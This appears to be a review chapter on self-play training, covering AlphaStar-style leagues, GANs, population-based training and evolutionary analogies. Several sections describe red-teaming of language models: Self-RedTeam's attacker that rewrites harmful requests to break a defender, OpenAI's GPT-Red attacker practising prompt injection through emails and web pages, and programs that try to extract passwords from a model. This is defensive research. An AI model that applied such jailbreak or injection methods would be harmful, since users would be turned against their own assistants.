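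Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league at Tencent in *TStarBot-X*. Their system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30. They trained only Zerg agents and used only one map. They began with AlphaStar's three roles, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

The agents got stronger but didn't develop a wide range of strategies. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league also used very few kinds of unit. Giving exploiters as many steps between resets as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, the exploiters couldn't catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

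Han and colleagues then changed how exploiters start. They trained six extra imitators, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used these as starting points. They also let some exploiters inherit from earlier ones. After a training period, such an exploiter continues from an earlier snapshot that is the latest in its line and wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent. If several snapshots qualify, it uses the one closest to 50%. If none do, it returns to an imitator.

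An alternative type of exploiter always continued training from the exploiter with the best record against the main agent. If its training periods were too short, it filled the league with strong opponents that played similarly, which disrupted the main agent's training. Han and colleagues left it out of their final run.

They also wrote a few rules to guide the main agent, such as building anti-air defences after seeing the opponent's air units. Their imitator was weaker than AlphaStar's, so staying close to it held the main agent back. They kept the penalty for moving away from the imitator but added one for moving away from the agent's own previous snapshot. This snapshot was updated as training progressed, like the reference policy in DeepNash.

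Han and colleagues compared these changes in week-long runs. The more varied exploiters clearly improved the main agent but only slightly improved the league as a whole. The written rules had little effect, while the penalty based on the previous snapshot gave a large improvement.

The final run lasted 57 days and produced 583 snapshots. Its main agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two ranked Master and two ranked Grandmaster. Both Masters specialised in other races but had to play Zerg, so the agents' 24 wins against them are less impressive.

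Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods can't succeed with so much less computing power, but their evidence suggests that scale was only part of the problem. In AlphaStar's recorded games against humans, they found that its Zerg agent used just four kinds of unit whenever both players were Zerg, so even the full league seems to have settled on a narrow style in that match-up. Training all three races together may have forced AlphaStar's agents to learn more. The Tencent agents also had a much smaller network and a weaker imitation model.

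Han and colleagues also argue that DeepMind should have used some of the main exploiters' computing power elsewhere, because these exploiters could rarely catch up with AlphaStar's main agents later in training. Vinyals and colleagues took the same decline as a sign of robustness. Both could be right, since an exploiter that keeps losing may have few weaknesses left to find or may need more time to find them.

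### Later leagues often do without trained exploiters

Exploiters take a lot of computing resources. They made up nine of AlphaStar's 12 learners, and each used as many chips as a main agent. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of self-play that the league's three roles greatly increase the resources needed for training. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on the same three roles and is designed to need less data. Another StarCraft league from 2023 ran 2,400 simultaneous games per learner, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000.

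Prioritised fictitious self-play is easier to adopt because it needs only a store of snapshots and a record of results. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it because sampling opponents equally wastes games on those that are too weak or too strong, which is much the same reason Vinyals and colleagues give. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses it to choose opponents from a pool of snapshots, saved every 200 updates, and one other fixed agent. At the same time, the learner plays 40 other games against hand-written programs.

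In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent races against its own snapshots 75% of the time and otherwise against opponents drawn from 20 fixed policies. Four of these policies learned only to drive fast laps, without considering opponents. The other 16 are copies of four agents that trained together, saved at various stages. The co-trained agents had learned to coordinate with each other, but not with unfamiliar drivers. The laser tag agents in Lanctot and colleagues' experiment had similarly adapted to their own training partners.

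*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a fixed-size league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. In AlphaStar, exploiters attack the main agent so that it learns to defend itself. The flawed poker players instead give the main agent practice at exploiting others.

The real-time strategy, racing and poker systems get much of their variety from opponents that the developers prepared in advance. This takes less compute than training exploiters throughout, but a fixed opponent can't adapt when the learner develops a new weakness. The learner's past versions may not expose the weakness either, if none of them learned the strategy that exploits it.

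## How do paired roles, such as attacker and defender, train each other?

In some kinds of co-training, the two sides have different jobs, unlike AlphaStar's exploiters and main agents, which play the same game for the same reward. One side might produce forgeries while the other detects them, or one might write problems for the other to solve. Each side's output becomes training material for the other. Each side may have only one model, or a single model may play both.

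### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known early example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into fake examples, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator network $D$ receives an example $x$, real or fake, and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same formula:

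$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term of $V$ is high when the discriminator labels real examples as real, and the second is high when it labels generated ones as fake. The discriminator's updates raise $V$ and the generator's updates lower it.

Suppose an example occurs with density $p$ among the real data and $q$ among the fakes. The discriminator's best output $D$ maximises $p \log D + q \log(1-D)$, which gives $D = p/(p+q)$. If the fakes have exactly the same distribution as the real data, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and the pair is at equilibrium.

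Training may circle this equilibrium instead of reaching it. Suppose every real example is the number 0, the generator produces a single number $x$, and the discriminator has one weight $y$. It gives a number $a$ the probability $\sigma(-ya)$ of being real, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Then

$$V = \log \tfrac{1}{2} + \log \sigma(xy)$$

Since $\sigma$ is an increasing function, the generator lowers $V$ by lowering $xy$, and the discriminator raises $V$ by raising $xy$, just as in the earlier $xy$ game. Both gradients now include the same extra factor, $\sigma(-xy)$, which changes the pair's speed but not its path, so the pair still moves in a circle.

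If the generator starts at 1, the discriminator learns that larger numbers are more likely to be fake, so the generator lowers its number. When it reaches 0, the perfect solution, the discriminator still rates lower numbers as more likely to be real, so the generator continues to −1. The discriminator then has to learn the opposite rule. Real GANs have millions of weights and don't always behave like this, but the example shows that they can pass through a perfect solution without settling there.

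Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, count GANs as self-play, and similar pairings now appear in language-model research. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector of false statements using a generator that also improves. *SPADE* (2026) describes SPIN, a 2024 method that trains a language model to tell its own answers from human-written ones. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects this kind of training to adversarial imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples by trying to fool a discriminator.

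In a GAN, the generator and discriminator are opponents, but neither has rival variants. There is only one generator, and the discriminator could not replace it. Foxes and hares also adapt to each other, but a fox that catches more hares mainly gains an advantage over other foxes. A GAN has the equivalent of one fox and one hare, and training modifies both regardless of which is winning.

### One model as attacker and defender

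Developers of language models often use red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful replies so that the developers can train the model to resist. Normally the attacks come first and the fixes later. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues combine the two in a system called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025. A single model plays both roles:

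1. As attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder to handle correctly.
2. As defender, it replies to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A separate judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

The defender gains or loses one reward for the harmlessness of its reply and another for refusing when it should and answering when it should. The attacker gets the opposite. If each reward is worth one point, the scores are:

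| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +2 | −2 |
| harmful | harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | harmful | −2 | +2 |
| harmless | harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the original request's intent, and both roles earn a bonus for separating their private reasoning from their answers, so the complete reward isn't exactly zero-sum.

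Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium in a simplified version of this game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender's average score at equilibrium can't be negative, because it could always refuse. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could push the average below zero by using that prompt every time, which would contradict the equilibrium. But the replies are only safe according to the judge, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

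The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. They also tried adding ordinary conversations to both kinds of training:

| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak test | Attacks that succeed, WildGuard test | Conversation win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
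| none beyond the original model | 74.2% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 22.5% |
| both roles | 27.2% | 5.4% | 21.0% |
| defender only, with conversations | 50.5% | 12.2% | 35.5% |
| both roles, with conversations | 37.2% | 8.0% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer in both comparisons. Adding the conversations reduced that safety somewhat but restored the model's general quality. Self-play without the conversations took 44–48% longer than defender-only training, so extra training might explain part of its advantage. When the conversations were included, the two methods took about the same time on the one model for which the researchers report training time.

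The Self-RedTeam paper also tests an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. This attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from Self-RedTeam's co-trained attacker. Only about 60% of the lone attacker's rewrites preserved the original intent. An attacker can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed defender, so training gives it little incentive to find others. That tactic stops working once the defender can learn to resist it.

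The resulting models are still far from the equilibrium in the theorem. An attack system that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 66% of cases after the training, down from 76% before.

### What happens to the loser?

As when AlphaZero plays both White and Black, Self-RedTeam has no separate winner to copy. For a single game, its update is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_{\text{attack}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attack}) + A_{\text{reply}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{reply})$$

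where each $A$ measures how much better than usual that role did. If an attack succeeds, the first term makes similar attacks more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. Both terms change the same weights $\theta$, so neither role can persist at the other's expense.

The roles can still interfere with each other, since a change that helps the model attack might also affect how it replies. Self-RedTeam reduces this problem by comparing each role's results with what is usual for that role. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say this was critical for learning from two opposite rewards.

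### Learning to reason from simple games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses one set of weights for both players, but it trains language models on zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation) and then tests them on mathematics and general reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and its instructions specify which player it is. Both players receive a reward only at the end of the game.

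One seat may have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and seat $p$, and subtracts it from the latest result $R_p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. Ignoring the small change that the latest game makes to each average, a draw then counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second, and a win counts as 0.6 for the first and 1.4 for the second. If both players shared a single average, which would be zero, training would tend to reinforce whatever the first player did, including its mistakes.

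When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the separate averages, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against a random opponent. Two fixed language models were useful opponents at first, but progress stalled once the learner found strategies that beat them. Against one of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model, in contrast, always won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

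These win rates alone don't show that the first learner was exploiting a fixed opponent while self-play remained challenging, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret them. A learner that was really improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a model that had stopped improving would win about half its games against a recent copy. The reasoning tests are stronger evidence, and self-play did better on those.

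The following scores are averages over eight reasoning tests. The middle column is for models that learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

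The gains are large for the two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and small for the other two. Ordinary later training might therefore also teach some of what the base models learned, such as how to work through a problem and present an answer. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Mastering a three-card game probably doesn't require much new mathematical ability, so self-play may mostly have made the model use abilities it already had.

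SPIRAL's training games are between two copies of the current model, so it has no rival variants either. Its older versions are used to measure win rates.

### Why Absolute Zero isn't zero-sum

In Absolute Zero, one model plays both a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. A task might give the solver a program and an input and ask for the output, or give it the program and an output and ask for an input that produces it. A computer runs the program to check the answer, so the tasks need no human-written solutions.

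Let $s$ be the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds. The proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and, in the basic version of the reward, 0 for a wrong one. With eight attempts per task, the rewards are:

| Attempts solved | Proposer | Solver's average | Total |
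|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the solver sometimes succeeds, the solver loses whatever the proposer gains by making a task harder. But if the task becomes impossible, both get nothing. In a zero-sum game, an impossible task would be the proposer's best move, and the solver would learn nothing from it. The full reward also deducts half a point for a wrong answer in the correct format, so the sum of the two rewards also varies among tasks the solver solves only some of the time.

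Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can only just manage, although they say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2 before training. The strongest comparable model in the study, trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6.

The contest between the roles explains only part of the improvement. In a test with a different starting model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer and trained only the solver, the average still reached 45.4, which is 80% of the gain. The proposer continued to use the solver's latest weights, so its tasks could still change as the model improved. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from practising on tasks with reliable answers.

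Absolute Zero also keeps a store of past tasks and shows them to the proposer as examples. The store resembles the memory in fictitious self-play, but it contains no old models and therefore no rival variants.

### Separate weights and stored opponents

A developer can instead give each role its own weights. R-Zero, a 2025 system, starts with two copies of the same language model and trains one to set problems and the other to solve them. According to *SPADE*, this worked better than using a single model, but progress stopped after a few rounds. Separate weights prevent one role's updates from interfering with the other's. But the two models don't compete for survival, because R-Zero keeps training both regardless of which does better.

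Adding past versions gives the learner more opponents, with the same advantages and drawbacks as in other games. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) mixes the latest snapshot with older ones, much as OpenAI Five did. The system in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chooses the $k$th snapshot with probability proportional to $k^{0.9}$, so with 100 snapshots, the newer half would supply about 73% of the opponents drawn from the learner's own history.

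Training against past versions can also be less effective than training against the current one. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a card-game agent that trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the strongest hand-written opponent, compared with 40.6% for one that trained against earlier versions of itself. The paper suggests that the variety of opponents might help in longer training runs.

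Language models can also retrain on old weaknesses without storing old opponents. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains the model again on past exchanges in which it scored badly. This may stop the model from forgetting a defence, but a recorded attack can't adapt when the model learns to resist it.

### A language model that breeds rival programs

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, use a language model to write competing programs, much as Hennes and colleagues later did for rock-paper-scissors. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Dharna and colleagues compare three ways to store the programs:

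- The simplest keeps one program per side and repeatedly asks the language model to improve it.
- The second keeps every program that is sufficiently new, regardless of how well it performs.
- The third also adds new kinds of program, but if a program closely resembles a stored one, it keeps only the better of the two.

The third method does have rival variants. In a game of tag between two simulated cars, a pursuer can lose its place in the archive to a similar pursuer that performs better. Dharna and colleagues liken this to comparing an ant's speed with that of other ants, not cheetahs. Because a winner replaces only a similar pursuer, one good strategy doesn't eliminate all the others or fill the archive with copies of itself.

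This method had the highest combined score for quality and variety in the car game. But when the best programs from each method played each other, the differences in their results could have been due to chance.

Dharna and colleagues also tested the methods on a game in which programs try to extract a password from a language model. Attackers from all three methods beat the first six levels of defence but not the seventh. The researchers then reversed the task, and the language model wrote defences that stopped all 18 attackers tested. Even a version that received no results from previous games could do this, so this success is not good evidence that competition helped.

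### Attack and defence at OpenAI

OpenAI has used paired training on its production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a separate attacker model that looks for ways to break OpenAI's other models. It mainly practises prompt injection, placing instructions in material such as an email or web page so that a model follows them against its user's wishes. Training rewards the attacker for valid attacks that succeed and the defender for resisting them and completing its original task.

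In smaller experiments, both sides learned at the same time. Defenders became more robust when their attacker was learning than when it was frozen. Attackers that trained alone against one defender did worse against unfamiliar defenders, which agrees with the Self-RedTeam results.

Having several defenders also mattered, because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early attacker against nine frozen models, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. The attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, so the defenders provided some of the variety that AlphaStar's league gets from exploiters.

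OpenAI trained the final version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. In the paper's general description, the defenders learn alongside the attacker, but its account of this run lists only past models, up to GPT-5.5, as defenders and doesn't make clear whether they kept learning. If they were frozen, the attacker had a fixed objective, and the two sides adapted to each other only from one generation of models to the next.

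The defenders are rival variants only in the sense that they differ from one another and the attacker's success depends on which ones are present. Wallace and colleagues don't describe any rule by which a defender that resists more attacks is copied or replaces another.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it generated attacks with GPT-Red and included them in the model's reinforcement learning. GPT-Red's attacks then succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios kept out of training. This partly measures resistance to the attacker used in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted a collection of attacks written by people who had not been able to adapt them to the model.

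These statements cover training for robustness. They don't show that OpenAI uses self-play to teach its models reasoning or other general skills, as SPIRAL and Absolute Zero do. GPT-Red's attacks were only part of GPT-5.6's training, because OpenAI mixed them with a wide range of other tasks.

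## Which parts of natural selection do these designs contain?

In most of the designs so far, winning changes a model's weights but doesn't produce more copies of the model. In nature, successful organisms leave more descendants, and their traits spread as a result. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970) what a population needs for this to happen:

- Variation: its members differ from one another.
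- Differences in fitness: some kinds of member survive and reproduce more than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness.

These conditions don't require genes or living things, so they could apply to neural networks. Suppose a developer has ten networks that score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an average of 5.5. If the developer deletes the two weakest and copies the two strongest once each, the average rises to 7.1 without any training.

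This gain requires all three conditions. If the ten networks had the same score, copying would change nothing. If the developer chose which networks to delete and copy at random, the average would be as likely to fall as to rise. If the new networks started from random weights and scored 0, instead of inheriting the winners' weights, the average would fall to 5.2.

Plain self-play has no variation in this sense, because there is only one current network. Each version has exactly one successor, however well it plays. Fictitious self-play and PSRO store many policies, some better than others, but a stored policy that wins doesn't leave more copies of itself.

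### Selection by degrees

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a process can meet conditions like these to different degrees. Clear cases can build complex adaptations such as eyes, while marginal cases meet the conditions but have little power to produce anything new. He compares populations on several features, including:

- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents
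- how much variation there is
- whether small changes in an organism usually cause small changes in its fitness
- whether one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's
- whether success depends on an organism's own traits or on its circumstances.

For example, a bacterium may divide more often because it happened to land near some sugar, but its offspring don't inherit that location. Similarly, a developer may copy a network that got a high score from a few lucky games, but the copies don't inherit the luck.

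### Population-based training

A developer has to choose various settings before training a network, such as the step size $\eta$. These are called hyperparameters, and a bad choice can ruin the training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjust the settings during training by running many networks side by side. In one version, each network repeats these steps:

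1. Train by gradient descent for a while.
2. Measure its performance and compare it with the rest of the population.
3. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. After copying, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training.

If every network in a population of 40 goes through these steps once, about eight replace their weights with a copy of another network's. Each of the top eight is copied once on average.

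This meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The networks differ in their weights and settings, the better ones get copied, and the copies inherit their weights exactly. Competition is also strong by Godfrey-Smith's standard, because the population size is fixed, so each new copy displaces another network.

However, gradient descent makes most of the changes to the weights, and the copies inherit whatever the original has learned. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, call this Lamarckian evolution, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Human children don't inherit skills this way, so a chess player's children have to learn the game from the beginning.

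Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues compared population-based training with training the same number of networks with random settings and no copying. On 15 tasks in a 3D simulation, copying raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, it raised the average from 147% to 181%.

They also tested whether the networks needed to inherit weights, settings or both. On four of the 3D tasks, copying both beat the random settings on all four, copying only the weights on two, and copying only the settings on one. The settings may have been less useful alone because the best ones change as a network learns. For example, a step size that suits a well-trained network may be too small for one that has just started training.

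In another test, 32 networks learned to translate English into German. The quality of a network's translations doesn't depend on the other 31, although they affect whether it gets copied. The population therefore has differential reproduction but no frequency-dependent payoff.

### What copying winners costs

Population-based training favours networks that are doing well now, even if others would eventually do better. Lowering the step size often gives a quick improvement, but training may go further if the step size stays high for longer. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that population-based training can therefore produce worse networks than a good hand-chosen schedule would. Natural selection has the same limitation, since it can't favour a trait for its usefulness to later generations.

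Copying also reduces variety. If networks only copy other members of the population, the number of surviving founders can fall but never rise. In two of their experiments, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues traced the ancestry of the final networks and found that all descended from a single initial network, although several branches survived for a long time before one took over.

Larger populations lose variety more slowly. With ten networks, population-based training did slightly worse than random settings on two of the four Atari games, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With 80 networks, it did better on all four.

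### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

DeepMind combined this copying with competition in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. In the game's Capture the Flag mode, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together in games of two against two, as described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). A later version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Science* in 2019.

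Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of play, on randomly generated maps. For every game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. If $P$ is the first agent's estimated chance of beating another, the probability of choosing that other agent was proportional to

$$e^{-(P - 0.5)^2 / 2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

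An agent that would lose to the first agent 90% of the time was therefore about 18 times less likely to join the game than an equally skilled one. The system then split the four agents at random into two teams, so an agent's results depended on its partners as well as its opponents. All four came from the current population, with no frozen snapshots.

### Rewards that evolve

An agent learns little about its individual moves from a reward for winning, because the reward comes too late. The researchers also discounted rewards by 1% for every step of delay, so a win 1,000 steps away (just over a minute) counted for less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value. When they used only this reward with plain self-play, the agents learned nothing.

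They therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged. Two processes ran at different speeds. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights of agent $p$ to increase its total internal reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, $w_p$ is the reward that agent $p$ gets for it, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount. Population-based training changed $w_p$ and favoured agents that won more games. An agent that got a large reward for tagging opponents would learn to tag them, but its reward scheme would spread only if tagging helped the agent win.

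The system periodically compared two agents by estimating how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If one was clearly better, the weaker agent copied its weights, rewards and training settings. The preprint gives the condition for copying as a win probability below 70%. Taken literally, that would make evenly matched agents overwrite each other, so the rule presumably required the better agent to win about 70% of the time. A lead of about 74 Elo points would be enough, because each team has two copies, which doubles the gap.

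After copying, each reward had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, so about half of all copies would inherit all 13 rewards unchanged. Over the run, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled.

### How well did the agents play?

In a tournament with 40 human players, the agents won more often than the strongest humans. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The agents had faster reactions and more accurate aim, but these advantages didn't explain the whole difference. When DeepMind slowed the agents' responses, strong humans still won only 21% of the time.

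Two professional games testers then tried to exploit a fixed pair of agents. After six hours of practice on one map, they could win consistently by sketching the agents' usual routes and staying off them. On randomly generated maps, they won only 25% of games even after 12 hours of practice. The agents had trained on random maps, where an opponent couldn't learn their routes this way, so neither training nor copying favoured less predictable routes.

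The researchers also tested simpler versions of the system. In one test, pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps without any opponents:

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population with copying, same rewards | 14 |
| Population with copying and evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full system, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

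Evolving the rewards added nine flags, but the better network added 14. The gain from 9 to 14 doesn't show the effect of copying alone, because the agents also had more varied partners and opponents. The test measures how well agents find their way and work together, not how well they compete. In full games, the complete system performed well above strong humans, while self-play with the standard rewards levelled off below them.

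### Selection with rivals present

Capture the Flag meets Lewontin's conditions, and its selection is frequency-dependent because each agent's score depends on which other agents are in the population. If agents with a certain weakness are common, those that exploit it will win more, rise in the ratings and get copied. As they spread, fewer agents have the weakness, so exploiting it becomes less useful.

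It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. Copying depended on Elo ratings, which give each agent a single number. If one agent did better than another against every opponent, it would spread regardless of the mix of agents in the population. Agents were also matched with others of similar skill, so the most common type wasn't necessarily the one an agent met most often.

### Did the first AlphaStar copy its winners?

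The earlier version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in January 2019, is harder to classify. Arulkumaran and colleagues describe it as a form of population-based training in which the winner's weights overwrite the loser's. If they are right, it would have had frequency-dependent selection too.

In DeepMind's account, the league began with agents that imitated humans. At each iteration, DeepMind branched new competitors from existing ones, which it froze and kept in the league. The new competitors could have different opponents or objectives, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit. DeepMind says the method took "the ideas of population-based and multi-agent reinforcement learning further".

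Branching gives new competitors their parents' weights, so this version had heredity. But DeepMind doesn't say that the best competitors branched more often. If every competitor had exactly one descendant, there would be no selection, even if the descendants played very differently. Freezing also preserved the originals, whereas overwriting would have removed the losers.

DeepMind reports that risky early attacks disappeared from the league as training progressed. Selection could have caused this, but so could ordinary learning, since each agent trained against rivals that had learned to stop such attacks.

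Arulkumaran and colleagues wrote before DeepMind published a full technical description. Irpan, in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, also thought AlphaStar used population-based training, but noted that most details were still vague. When the final version came out, Inverse quoted DeepMind as saying that the earlier version had "stitched together agents produced by a variety of methods and algorithms". That version may therefore not have followed a single rule for deciding which agents had descendants. The available evidence supports inheritance but doesn't confirm that winners replaced losers.

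### The final league has no inheritance between learners

According to DeepMind, the final league used no agents from earlier experiments, and Vinyals and colleagues describe no rule for copying one learner's weights to another.

All three main agents keep training, regardless of which does best. When an exploiter saves a snapshot, its chance of resetting to the human-imitation network is the same whether it succeeded or ran out of time.

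The final league therefore has variation and differences in success, but successful learners leave no more descendants than unsuccessful ones. This is partly deliberate, because an exploiter that starts again from human play may find a different weakness, while one that inherited a winner's weights would probably repeat the winner's strategy.

In Han and colleagues' smaller StarCraft league, some exploiters inherited weights from earlier ones. The type that always continued from the most successful exploiter came closest to copying winners, but the researchers left it out of their final run.

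### Payoffs can depend on frequency without any selection

A league and a population under natural selection can have the same payoffs and still develop differently. In the earlier population of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, paper averages 0.3 a game, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Suppose that each type's number of copies grows or shrinks in proportion to its average payoff, so paper grows by 30% while rock shrinks by 10% and scissors by 20%:

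| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 15% |

Paper is now more common than rock, so scissors starts winning on average and its share grows. This is a simple version of the replicator equation, with separate generations instead of continuous time.

Now suppose the three types are frozen snapshots in a league, and an engineer's rule draws them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Paper still averages 0.3 a game, but after a million games the shares haven't changed. The payoffs depend on the frequencies, but winning doesn't change the frequencies.

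### Lizards that play rock-paper-scissors

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found a natural version of this game among side-blotched lizards in California, which they described in *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (1996). Males come in three types with different throat colours:

- Orange males are aggressive. They hold large territories with several females and can push out blue males.
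- Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow males away.
- Yellow males have no territory. They look like females and sneak onto the territories of orange males, which are too large to guard well.

Sinervo and Lively used field observations to estimate how well each type did when the others were common. Each type could spread when it was rare and the type it beats was common, and then the type that beats it could displace it. Their model predicted that the three types' shares would rise and fall, as they did over six years in the field.

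Six years is too short to establish that the cycle keeps repeating. But the changes in the males' success also fitted the explanation, since each type did better or worse depending on which others were common. When orange males fathered more young, more of the next generation's males were orange, without anyone having to set the number.

### Bacteria that lose the game

Selection can also end a competition by eliminating one of the competitors. In *Local Dispersal Promotes Biodiversity in a Real-Life Game of Rock–Paper–Scissors* (2002), Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison called colicin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The poisonous strain kills the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisonous one because making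 the poison slows growth even more.

Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together under different conditions. In a shaken flask, where all the cells mixed, the poisonous strain wiped out the sensitive one. With no strain left that could outgrow it, the resistant strain then displaced the poisonous one. The same thing happened on a flat plate if the researchers mixed the cells whenever they moved them to fresh food. When they preserved the pattern of cells on the plate, all three strains survived, because each cell competed only with its neighbours and patches of each strain kept spreading into patches of the strain it could displace.

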